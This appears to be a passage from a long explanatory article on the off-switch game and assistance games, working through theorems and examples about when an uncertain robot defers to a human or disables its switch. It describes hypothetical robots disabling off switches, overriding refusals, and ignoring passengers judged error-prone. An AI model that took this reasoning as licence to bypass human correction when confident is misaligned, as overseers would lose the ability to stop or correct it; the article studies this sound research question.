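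Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors describe the model in *Corrigibility* as essentially the same as their random-switch model. This is a little unfair, since in the random-switch model *P* is fixed, while the robot that Soares and colleagues describe can change the chance of a press, and much of their paper is about stopping it from wanting to. The two models do share a feature that matters more. In neither does a press tell the robot anything about whether its plan was a good one. (Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's work on safely interruptible agents is different again, as it deals with keeping interruptions from distorting what an agent learns.)

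### The human as a player

According to Hadfield-Menell's slides, the robot needs to value a shutdown differently when the human carries it out. To achieve this, he starts from ordinary AI design, in which a person writes a reward function and a machine maximizes it. He observes that this is already a cooperative game for two players, where the human's move is to write the function and the robot's is to take it literally. The robot could use other strategies, and taking the function literally is probably not the best one.

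The game he had in mind came from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which the same four researchers had written earlier that year. The paper starts from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward function they are maximizing. It describes two problems with giving a robot its goals this way. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" It should want the person to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from them would explain things and show it where the spare coffee is.

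Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or CIRL, is a game with these parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that stands for what the human cares about;
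- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor for later rewards.

At the start, only the human sees θ. The human and the robot then act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The robot's goal is always to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what θ is.

An example from the paper shows what the human gains by being a player. She and the robot make paperclips, each worth θ to her, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. Suppose also that the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assumes she makes whichever items are worth most to her.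 It then learns only that θ is below 0.5, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the same robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. CIRL therefore gives her a reason to teach the robot, even though the rules don't mention teaching.

*Assistance game* is a broader term than CIRL. Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that in any such game the human and the machine share a goal, which the human knows and the machine has to learn about by interacting with her. CIRL is meant to be the simplest case, with one human whose preferences stay the same. Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, but the robot in an assistance game, unlike an employee, has no wishes of its own. The two players can disagree about what to do only because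 one knows something that the other doesn't.

Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected giving a robot uncertainty about its utility function. Their example was a robot built to maximize people's inner satisfaction without knowing exactly what that involves. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The robot is uncertain, but its makers gave it the wrong way to resolve its uncertainty. The off-switch game takes up the idea they rejected and adds that the robot treats a press of the off switch as evidence about what the human wants.

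### The rules of the game

The robot has one action in mind, such as fetching the coffee, and moves first. It has three choices:

- **Act** (*a* in the paper). It goes ahead without giving the human a say. Disabling the switch is one way to do this.
- **Defer** (*w*(*a*)). It tells the human what it proposes to do, and waits.
- **Switch itself off** (*s*).

If the robot defers, the human either switches it off or allows the action, and the robot accepts her decision. Both players receive the payoffs below, where *U*<sub>a</sub> is the value of the action to the human.

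| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *U*<sub>a</sub> | *U*<sub>a</sub> |
| Defer | 0 | *U*<sub>a</sub> |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The game can always count being off as 0 because only the difference between acting and being off affects anyone's choice. In the random-switch model, coffee was worth 1 and being off was worth 0, 2 or 1. Subtracting the value of being off from the value of coffee gives a *U*<sub>a</sub> of 1, −1 or 0. The designer of the earlier robot had to pick one of these cases before the robot set out. In the game, the robot can start with a probability for each case, and the human knows which is true.

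Filan asked about the odd feature that the robot decides whether the human may switch it off. Hadfield-Menell answered that the game was meant to measure the incentive to avoid oversight, so the robot needed an option without oversight. The robot's option to switch itself off looks less useful, and the paper says it is there for completeness. Hadfield-Menell gives a better reason in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Without this option, a designer could get a robot to defer by making it want to be off and letting only the human switch it off. This is the frightened-customers problem again, and the option exposes it because a robot that wants to be off will switch itself off.

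The thesis also adds an opening turn in which the human gives the robot some information about what she wants, perhaps as an imperfect objective. The robot then chooses among its three options with whatever uncertainty remains. This is closer to real use, where the owner has already asked for coffee.

A single function describes the human. For each value of *U*<sub>a</sub>, π(*U*<sub>a</sub>) is the probability that she allows the action, so deferring is worth

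E[π(*U*<sub>a</sub>) × *U*<sub>a</sub>],

where the average is over the robot's beliefs about *U*<sub>a</sub>. The random-switch model is the special case in which π is 0.9 whatever *U*<sub>a</sub> may be.

Uncertainty doesn't change the robot's choice in that special case. Suppose the robot thinks *U*<sub>a</sub> is equally likely to be 3 or −1. Acting is worth the average, 1, and deferring is worth 0.9 of that, so the robot disables its switch just as it did when it was sure the coffee was worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is well known for Markov decision processes, where an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function may as well act on the average. The result changes only if π rises with *U*<sub>a</sub>, so that the human is more likely to stop a bad action than a good one. A press is then evidence that the action is bad, unlike a lightning strike, and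 under suitable conditions a robot unsure of *U*<sub>a</sub> does best by deferring.

The robot in the model has an objective, the human's payoff, and pursues it as single-mindedly as the coffee robot pursued coffee. But it doesn't know how much its action would contribute to that payoff. So Russell describes the model loosely when he answers the coffee argument in his January 2017 slides by saying that the robot "isn't given an objective".

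Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model that represents many more complicated situations. They suggest that, at the extreme, its two players could represent humanity and all AI systems. They also list complications they chose to omit, including a cost for disabling the switch, a second human, and a human who is unsure what the robot is planning. The table compares the game with the coffee story.

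| In the coffee story | In the off-switch game |
|---|---|
| Fetching the coffee | One proposed action, worth *U*<sub>a</sub> to the human |
| A fixed goal that the robot knows | The human's payoff, which the robot knows only as a set of probabilities |
| Someone who might press the switch | A player who knows *U*<sub>a</sub> and chooses accordingly |
| A 10% chance of a shutdown | No fixed chance: it depends on *U*<sub>a</sub> and on how the human decides |
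| Being "dead", which is bad because no coffee arrives | An outcome worth 0, which is better than acting if *U*<sub>a</sub> is negative |
| Disabling the switch, at a cost *c* | Part of acting, at no cost |
| Stopping to ask the owner (not in the story) | Deferring, which takes no time or effort |
| Tasering the other customers | Left out, except as something that could make *U*<sub>a</sub> negative |
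| Coffee again tomorrow | Left out: the robot makes one decision |
| Talking the owner out of pressing the switch | Left out: the robot cannot influence her choice once it defers |
| Copying itself or building other machines | Left out |

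## Why does an uncertain robot let itself be switched off?

An uncertain robot has a reason to allow a shutdown because the human knows whether its plan is a good one, and her decision passes that knowledge on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure what this is worth to the robot with a number called Δ (delta), the *incentive to defer*. It is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better of the two alternatives:

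Δ = E[π(*U*<sub>a</sub>) × *U*<sub>a</sub>] − max{E[*U*<sub>a</sub>], 0}.

As before, *U*<sub>a</sub> is the value of the action to the human, and π is the probability that she allows it. The second term is the most the robot can expect without asking, since it will act if the average of *U*<sub>a</sub> is above 0 and switch itself off if the average is below 0. The robot does best by deferring if Δ is positive and by deciding for itself if Δ is negative.

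### Booking a hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot isn't sure how much she would like the booking, and treats every value of *U*<sub>a</sub> from −40 to 60 as equally likely. The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) works through the arithmetic in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*.

Six tenths of that range is above 0, and the average there is 30. The other four tenths is below 0, with an average of −20. Booking without asking is therefore worth

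0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 18 − 8 = 10.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so a robot that couldn't ask would book the hotel. If it asks, Alice says yes when the hotel is good for her and no when it isn't. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

which makes Δ equal to 8. Those 8 points are the bad bookings that Alice prevents.

Now suppose that Alice approves 60% of proposals whatever they are worth to her. She says yes exactly as often as before, but deferring is now worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ is −4. The robot should book the hotel without asking. The whole difference between 18 and 6 comes from the link between Alice's decision and *U*<sub>a</sub>. (In statistics, this 12 is the *covariance* of the two, a measure of how far they rise and fall together.)

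The same link explains why the robot would accept a refusal. When the first Alice says no, the robot learns that *U*<sub>a</sub> is between −40 and 0. Its estimate drops from 10 to −20, so it would now rather be off than make the booking. The robot learns nothing when the second Alice says no, so its estimate stays at 10 and it would overrule her if it could. The game doesn't allow that once the robot has deferred, but the robot would accept the first Alice's refusal even without this rule.

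### Theorem 1

The general result needs Δ in a slightly different form. Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so Δ is the smaller of these:

- the gain from deferring instead of acting, E[−*U*<sub>a</sub> × (1 − π(*U*<sub>a</sub>))];
- the gain from deferring instead of switching off, E[*U*<sub>a</sub> × π(*U*<sub>a</sub>)].

For the hotel, the gain over acting is 8 and the gain over switching off is 18, so Δ is 8.

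Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human *rational* if she allows the action exactly when *U*<sub>a</sub> is not negative. For such a human, π is 1 when *U*<sub>a</sub> is 0 or more, and 0 when it is less. The factor 1 − π then removes every case except the bad ones from the gain over acting, and the factor π removes every case except the good ones from the gain over switching off. What remains is

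Δ = min{ E[−*U*<sub>a</sub> | *U*<sub>a</sub> < 0] × Pr(*U*<sub>a</sub> < 0), E[*U*<sub>a</sub> | *U*<sub>a</sub> > 0] × Pr(*U*<sub>a</sub> > 0) }.

The vertical bar means "given that". Δ is the average size of a loss times the chance of a loss, or the average size of a gain times the chance of a gain, whichever is smaller. For the hotel these are 20 × 0.4 = 8 and 30 × 0.6 = 18.

Theorem 1 has two parts, both of which assume a rational human:

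1. Δ is never negative, so deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives.
2. If the robot gives some probability to *U*<sub>a</sub> being above 0 and some to its being below 0, Δ is positive, and deferring is the only best choice.

The first part follows because each product in the formula multiplies a size by a probability, and neither can be negative. For the second part, if there is any chance of a loss, there is some amount above 0 that the loss has a positive chance of exceeding. Deferring gains at least that amount times that chance, so avoiding losses is worth something even if they can be arbitrarily close to 0. In the hotel example, there is a 20% chance of a loss greater than 20, so deferring must gain at least 4 over booking at once, and it actually gains 8. The same argument works for the good cases.

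The converse also holds. If the robot rules out either a loss or a gain, one of the products is 0, and so is Δ. So with a rational human, the robot has a positive incentive to defer exactly when it thinks the action might be good but might also be bad.

The theorem also covers a robot that would otherwise do nothing. Suppose *U*<sub>a</sub> ranges from −60 to 40, so the hotel is more likely to be a mistake. Its average value is −10, and a robot that couldn't ask would switch itself off. If it asks, there is a 40% chance that Alice will approve a booking worth 20 to her on average, so deferring is worth 8. The incentive that stops the robot from overriding Alice also stops it from switching itself off without consulting her. At least within the game, this meets Hadfield-Menell's requirement that the robot should be useful as well as corrigible.

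### Deferring is never worse, whatever the hotel is worth

We can prove the first part of the theorem more briefly, without probabilities, by listing what each choice yields for different values of *U*<sub>a</sub>.

| True value of the hotel to Alice | Book without asking | Switch off | Defer to a rational Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
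| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In every row, deferring yields max(*U*<sub>a</sub>, 0), the larger of the other two payoffs. Acting yields the same payoff when the hotel is good, and switching off does when it is bad, but a robot that doesn't ask has to choose between them without knowing which row it is in. Decision theorists say that deferring *weakly dominates* both alternatives, meaning it is never worse than either and sometimes better.

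This is a stronger claim than one about averages. A robot that believed the range was −40 to 60 when it was really −400 to 1 would still lose nothing by deferring. Its beliefs about the hotel affect how much it expects to gain by deferring, but they can't make deferring a mistake.

The argument depends on the last column being right. The robot must be correct in thinking that Alice will refuse every bad booking and allow every good one, and asking her must cause no loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in statistics that information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that getting it causes no loss.

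### The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes confident

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning still works if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. Neth illustrates this by changing the range to −10 to 90, so that the robot is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ falls from 8 to 0.5 but is still positive.

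This modest change in belief cuts Δ to a sixteenth of its former size. Δ is the chance of a bad booking times the average loss from one, and both have dropped to a quarter of what they were, the chance from 40% to 10% and the loss from 20 to 5. At 99% confidence, with a range of −1 to 99, Δ would be 0.005.

An incentive this small is easy to outweigh. Suppose Alice loses 1 point by taking the time to answer the robot's question. With the original range, deferring is still worth 17 against 10 for booking at once, so the robot asks. With the range of −10 to 90, deferring is worth 39.5 against 40, so the robot books without asking. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes that no points are lost by asking. But outside the game, the size of Δ matters as well as its sign.

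The example also shows that the robot has a reason to ask Alice only if it is unsure whether she will like the hotel at all, not just how much she will like it. If the range moves up once more, to 0 to 100, it is still as wide as the other two and has the same standard deviation of about 29, so by that measure the robot is just as uncertain about Alice's preferences. But Δ is 0, because the robot already knows what she will say.

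Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a rational human, the formula works out as

Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of that point. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the robot assigns a 16% chance to its action being harmful, and Δ is about 0.08. If the standard deviation rises to 3, the chance of harm rises to 37%, the possible harms become larger, and Δ is about 0.76. The table gives Δ for some other beliefs.

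| Mean of the robot's belief | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 3.99 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 3.51 |
| 3 or −3 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 2.67 |

Δ increases from left to right, as the robot becomes less certain, and decreases from top to bottom, as its best guess moves away from 0 in either direction. The human's decision is worth most to a robot with a mean of 0, which can't tell whether to act or switch off. A normal distribution, unlike the hotel ranges, always has some probability on both sides of 0, so Δ never quite reaches 0, though it is negligible in the bottom left corner.

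### A robot that is already sure

The coffee robot is the extreme case because it has no doubt about what its errand is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover such robots in Corollary 1, which supposes that the robot has a *point belief*, meaning that it puts all its probability on a single value of *U*<sub>a</sub>.

Suppose the robot is sure that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice. It gets 10 if it books at once, while deferring gets it 10 if she approves and 0 if she refuses. If she is certain to approve, the two options are equal and Δ is 0. If there is a 1% chance that she will refuse, deferring is worth 9.9 and Δ is −0.1.

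Now suppose it is sure that the hotel is worth −10. By switching itself off, it gets 0. Deferring also gets it 0 if Alice is certain to refuse, but if there is a 1% chance that she will approve, Δ is again −0.1. Writing *u* for the value the robot is sure of, the general formula is

- Δ = −*u* × (1 − π(*u*)) if *u* is above 0;
- Δ = *u* × π(*u*) if *u* is 0 or below.

A robot with a point belief, meaning it is certain of an action's value, never gains by deferring to the human. It is indifferent only if the human is certain to make the choice the robot would have made anyway.

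The 2016 preprint has these two cases the wrong way round. If the hotel is certainly worth 10 and Alice is certain to approve it, the printed formula gives a Δ of 10. Deferring would then be worth 20, although the booking Alice would approve is worth only 10. Hadfield-Menell's thesis has the cases in the right order. The preprint also introduces the corollary as a condition for Δ to be greater than 0, but Δ cannot be positive under a point belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed this to "greater than or equal to" in the 2017 conference version.

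"The Off-Switch Game" states the corollary as "w(a) is optimal iff H is rational", where w(a) stands for deferring, H for the human and "iff" for "if and only if", and "optimal" includes a tie for best. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. If the robot is sure the hotel is worth 10, deferring is optimal as long as Alice would choose correctly about a hotel worth 10, however badly she would choose in cases the robot has ruled out.

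The coffee robot fits the formula exactly. It is sure that coffee is worth 1, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the switch, so Δ is −0.1. The same 0.1 was the most it would give up to disable the switch. If the hotel robot is sure that the hotel is worth 10 and Alice approves 60% of the time, Δ is −4, the same as for the unsure robot whose Alice approved 60% of proposals regardless of the hotel's value. Neither hotel robot can learn anything about that value from Alice's answer, because the first is already sure of it and the second's Alice is just as likely to approve a bad hotel as a good one.

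Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. They argue that a robot that really knows *U*<sub>a</sub> knows exactly what it is supposed to do, and should take steps to prevent the human from getting it wrong. This is sensible if the robot's certainty is justified, but the formula contains only the robot's belief, so a robot that is wrongly certain will behave the same way.

A robot that knew a person's preferences perfectly could still lack a point belief about *U*<sub>a</sub>, because *U*<sub>a</sub> also depends on facts about the world, and the human may know some that the robot doesn't. The robot might know precisely how Alice weighs comfort against price but not know that her meeting has moved to another city. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in a footnote responding to the idea that a robot with the right utility function would need no off switch.

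*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the corollary with a slightly more realistic model. The human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate her utilities before choosing among the same three options. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee this. The paper advises against building AI systems on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty.

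### Why designers can't just add more uncertainty

Uncertainty can make a robot defer, but adding more of it has drawbacks, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine in their preprint. They imagine a designer programming a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how *U*<sub>a</sub> varies across customers, and each customer will also give the robot a noisy hint about their own preferences. The designer can keep the robot unsure by making it believe that these hints are less reliable than they are, so that it learns little from them.

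The researchers calculated that when preferences and hints are normally distributed, the robot's incentive to defer keeps growing as its uncertainty, measured by standard deviation, increases. But its average value to its customers is highest when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence warrants, and falls beyond that point.

When only one action is possible, a robot loses nothing by asking when it hardly needs to, because asking carries no penalty in the game and a rational human always answers correctly. When several actions are possible, the robot also has to pick one to propose, and Alice's yes or no can't fix a poor choice.

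Suppose market research shows that customers value the Grand hotel at 20 on average and the Harbour at 10, with a standard deviation of 20 for each. Alice's hints suggest that the Grand is worth 20 to her and the Harbour 40. If the hints deserve as much weight as the market research, the robot should estimate the Harbour at 25, halfway between 10 and 40, and propose it. If the designer has told the robot to give hints only a tenth of the weight, it estimates the Harbour at 13 and proposes the Grand. By the robot's own calculation, Δ has risen from about 0.2 to 1.4, so it has more reason to consult Alice than before, but it consults her about the wrong hotel. Even counting her right to refuse, the Grand is worth about 20.5 to her, while the Harbour would have been worth about 25.2.

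The loss grows with the number of options, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found. To see why, suppose each hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere in the original range of −40 to 60, independently of the others. The robot proposes one hotel, which she may refuse. A robot that knows her preferences proposes the best one, while a robot that knows nothing about them has to pick at random.

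| Number of hotels | Expected value if the robot knows her preferences | Expected value if it knows nothing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 18 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 18 | 32.9 |

Alice's veto makes up for everything the robot doesn't know when there is only one hotel. When there are ten, the veto still protects her from a bad booking, but she misses most of the benefit of a well-informed assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that incentives for human oversight will probably be harder to create as the decisions facing AI systems become more complex. They support this with plots for one family of distributions, not a general proof. The loss also depends on Alice being limited to yes or no. If the robot could show her all ten hotels, she could pick the best herself, but she would then be doing most of the assistant's job.

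So the designer needs to give the robot an accurate sense of how much it doesn't know, because too much confidence makes it hard to correct and too little makes it ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* ends with the related question of whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to choose starting beliefs that favor deferring. The hotel figures suggest that such beliefs would lead to worse results wherever they depart from the evidence.

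Accuracy of this kind is hard to achieve. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that the theory implied investing heavily in estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value. He did not think that building a system as the literal solution to an assistance game would, by itself, do much to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In his view, the methods available at the time could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in a system advanced enough to be a threat.

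## What happens when the human makes mistakes?

A human who makes mistakes may block a good plan, so the robot can sometimes do better by not asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a car that offered such a young passenger an off switch would be acting irresponsibly. The car's job is clearly to drive safely to the school. Something could be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly work out what, let alone respond sensibly.

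Theorem 1 doesn't cover this passenger, because it assumes a rational human. The researchers replace her with a *noisily rational* human, who sometimes decides wrongly, but less often when more is at stake. The probability that she allows an action worth *U*<sub>a</sub> is

π(*U*<sub>a</sub>) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*<sub>a</sub>/β)),

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. She errs just as often over harmful actions, so she lets through an action worth −3 about 5% of the time. With β close to 0 she is almost perfectly rational, and with a very large β she might as well toss a coin.

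### Theorem 2

Suppose the robot's belief about *U*<sub>a</sub> follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

The terms have the following meanings:

- |μ| is the size of the mean, ignoring its sign. It is how much better the robot expects its own best guess to be than the opposite choice. The best guess is to act if μ is positive and to switch off if μ is negative.
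- Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human *corrects* the robot, meaning that she overrides this best guess. If the robot would otherwise act, she corrects it by pressing the switch.
- σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, a measure of its uncertainty.
- π′ is the slope of π, which is how fast the chance of her allowing the action rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is the average slope over the values the robot thinks possible.

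The robot would expect to lose |μ| × Pr(*C*) if corrections came at random. Because they depend on *U*<sub>a</sub>, it also gains σ² × E[π′], which equals the covariance between her decision and *U*<sub>a</sub>. The same covariance made one Alice's answer worth 12 points more than the other's in the hotel example. If the average slope E[π′] is negative, she tends to block the better actions, and deferring is always a mistake.

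The proof uses a standard fact about bell curves. If *X* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then for any smooth function *f*, E[*X* × *f*(*X*)] = μ × E[*f*(*X*)] + σ² × E[*f*′(*X*)]. With *U*<sub>a</sub> as *X* and π as *f*, the left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, and subtracting that from the value of deferring leaves σ² × E[π′] − μ × (1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance that she presses the switch.

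The table applies the theorem to a robot whose mean is 1 and a human whose β is 1.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Average slope | Gain from her judgment | Loss if corrections were random | Δ | Δ with a rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.991 | 0.387 | 0.604 | 0.76 |

The more certain robot acts without asking, and the less certain one asks the same person. Her average slope is lower in the second row because more of the possible values are far from 0, where she almost always decides correctly and a slightly better action hardly changes her answer. But the variance is nine times as large, which outweighs the lower slope.

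The point at which the robot starts to ask has a simple form. Take a possible gain of some size *u* and a possible loss of the same size. If μ is positive, the robot's bell curve makes the gain exp(2μ*u*/σ²) times as likely as the loss. The human's odds of judging either one correctly are exp(*u*/β) to 1. Over this pair of cases, deferring beats acting if her odds are better than the robot's. That is true for every *u* when

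σ² > 2μβ,

and for none when σ² is smaller than 2μβ. (If μ is negative, the same condition holds with |μ| in place of μ, and the robot's alternative is to switch off.) In the table 2μβ is 2, so the robot starts to ask when its standard deviation passes about 1.4.

Suppose the car's μ is 10 and its σ is 2, so the variance is 4. For a toddler with a β of 5, 2μβ is 100, which is greater than the variance, so the car drives on. For an adult with a β of 0.1, 2μβ is only 2, which is less than the variance, so the car should leave the switch within reach.

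The formula gives the right answer about the toddler, but it is a poor model of how toddlers behave. If driving on had a utility of −50, a passenger with a β of 5 would, according to the formula, fail to stop the car only about once in 22,000 times. Real toddlers don't become reliable when the danger is great. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that they consider only a very simple kind of error.

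### Good plans blocked and bad plans stopped

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both the bell curve and the formula for π. Its human is *p-rational*, meaning she picks the better option with probability *p*, which may differ between good and bad actions. The paper treats each of her mistakes as a correct choice by someone with the opposite preferences. This allows it to use ordinary game theory, which assumes rational players.

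A short calculation gives the rule for a robot that would rather act than switch off. If the human allows the action, deferring and acting have the same result. The two differ only when she blocks it. Blocking a good action loses its gain, and blocking a bad action avoids its loss. So the robot should act without asking if

P(good) × P(she blocks a good action) × mean gain > P(bad) × P(she blocks a bad action) × mean loss.

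The corresponding corollary in the paper contains slips. Its printed condition requires the sum of two quantities to be positive, but neither quantity is ever positive, so a robot that followed it would never act without asking. The rule above follows from the correct value for deferring, which appears in the proof of the paper's main theorem.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the car, and that a good trip is worth 10 and a faulty one is worth −100. If a toddler presses the off switch on 30% of trips, whether or not the car is faulty, the expected loss from stopping good trips is 0.99 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.97, and the expected harm avoided by stopping faulty ones is 0.01 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.3. The car should therefore keep the switch out of the toddler's reach. For an adult who stops 1% of good trips and 90% of faulty ones, the loss is 0.099 and the harm avoided is 0.9, so the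 car should defer to the adult. For a passenger who never presses the switch, both are 0, so deferring makes no difference.

If the robot would rather switch off than act, it should compare the expected harm from bad actions the human would wrongly allow with the expected benefit from good actions she would rightly allow. If the harm is greater, it switches off without asking.

Suppose that Alice makes mistakes at the same rate whether the hotel booking is good or bad. With the range of −40 to 60, a mistake loses 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 on average. Deferring to Alice gains 8 if she makes no mistakes, so it gains 8 − 26*ε* if her error rate is *ε*. The gain falls to 0 when *ε* is 8/26, or 30.8%.

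| Range of possible values | Δ if Alice makes no mistakes | Average cost of a mistake | Robot stops asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 26 | 30.8% |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 41 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 0.005 | 49 | 0.01% |

A more confident robot has less to gain by asking and, by its own estimate, more to lose from a wrong answer. A person who is right 98% of the time is accurate enough to make asking worthwhile for the robot in the top row, but not for the other two robots.

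These limits assume that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about one she hardly cares about. If her mistakes followed the noisily rational formula, most of them would be about hotels that made little difference to her. She could then be wrong nearly 8% of the time over the range of −10 to 90 before the robot stopped asking. Wängberg and colleagues say five numbers are enough to determine the robot's choice for any pattern of mistakes: the chance of a good action, the mean gain, the mean loss, and her reliability with good actions and with bad ones. That is true only if her mistakes don't depend on how much is at stake, both among good actions and among bad ones. Otherwise, the rule needs the mean gain and loss of the actions she blocks.

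*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two robots that can each choose between two actions or ask a p-rational human. The robots are unsure whether each has a best action regardless of what the other does, or whether its best action depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which game they are in, one of the robots asks more often as the human becomes less rational. The researchers call this counterintuitive and attribute it to the interaction between the robots.

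### Misleading signals and the robot's prior

The 1.2% limit comes from Neth, who uses it to argue that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference. The robot may mishear "yes" as "no". Alice may lie about what she wants, deceive herself, or give a misleading answer for strategic reasons. If the robot puts the chance of such an error above about 1.2%, it does best to book without asking. Neth adds that a similar example, like the one in the bottom row of the table, exists for any error rate above zero, as long as the robot is confident enough.

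Neth also separates deferring from learning. A robot that defers has to do what Alice says, while a robot that only learns from her answer can still make its own decision. Suppose that 2% of her answers are misleading. Deferring is then worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If the robot could ask and then decide for itself, and Alice refused, it would conclude that there was an 84% chance she really disliked the hotel. It would book anyway, so her answer would not change its decision. It believes that a bad stay would be no worse than -10 for her and a good one could be worth 90, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on those beliefs.

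A designer might try to stop this by making the robot assume that people never mislead. Neth doubts that anyone would want such a robot for important work, since many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology. One such task is playing the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances.

Neth concludes that the designer has to worry about the robot's *prior* again, meaning its initial beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down the right reward function, and a robot that always asked wouldn't need one. But Theorem 1 holds only for a perfect Alice. If she can make mistakes, whether the robot asks depends on its prior, which may be as hard to get right as the reward function.

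Suppose the robot believes that the range is −10 to 90 when it is really −90 to 10. If Alice never makes mistakes, the robot asks her before booking. She refuses nine hotels out of ten, and the robot's false belief does no harm. If the robot knows that she is wrong 2% of the time, it books without asking, and she loses 40 on average. Had it asked, she would have lost only 0.3 on average.

A referee of Neth's paper objected that a robot should not always defer if it can't be sure of learning what people want, as in the toddler example. Neth accepts that ignoring a poor judge can be rational, and that it looks acceptable from outside if the robot's prior is reasonable. But it can look very bad if the prior is strange. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident in the plan and slightly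 doubts people's answers, it goes ahead without asking. One such failure could be irreversible, and Neth sees no good reason to think that failures would be extremely rare.

The referee's reply is correct about how a well-informed robot should treat a poor judge, but it doesn't guarantee the designer that the robot will be well informed. A car that wrongly ignores an adult may be following the same rule as one that rightly ignores a toddler. The difference is whether the car's beliefs are accurate, and the designer may have no way to check that.

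### Should robots obey orders?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human in each round and decides whether to carry it out. As in CIRL, the robot has to infer what the human wants, in this case from her orders. She is only noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes.

A robot can sometimes serve its owner better by learning what she prefers than by always obeying her. For example, an owner orders coffee or tea every morning. Her favorite is worth 1 to her and the other drink is worth 0, but she is half asleep and orders her favorite only 80% of the time. A robot that always obeys averages 0.8 a morning. A robot that learns from her orders also obeys the first one, because the drink she asked for is probably her favorite. After nine orders for coffee and one for tea, the odds are 65,536 to 1 that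 she prefers coffee. From then on the robot brings coffee almost regardless of what she orders, and averages nearly 1.

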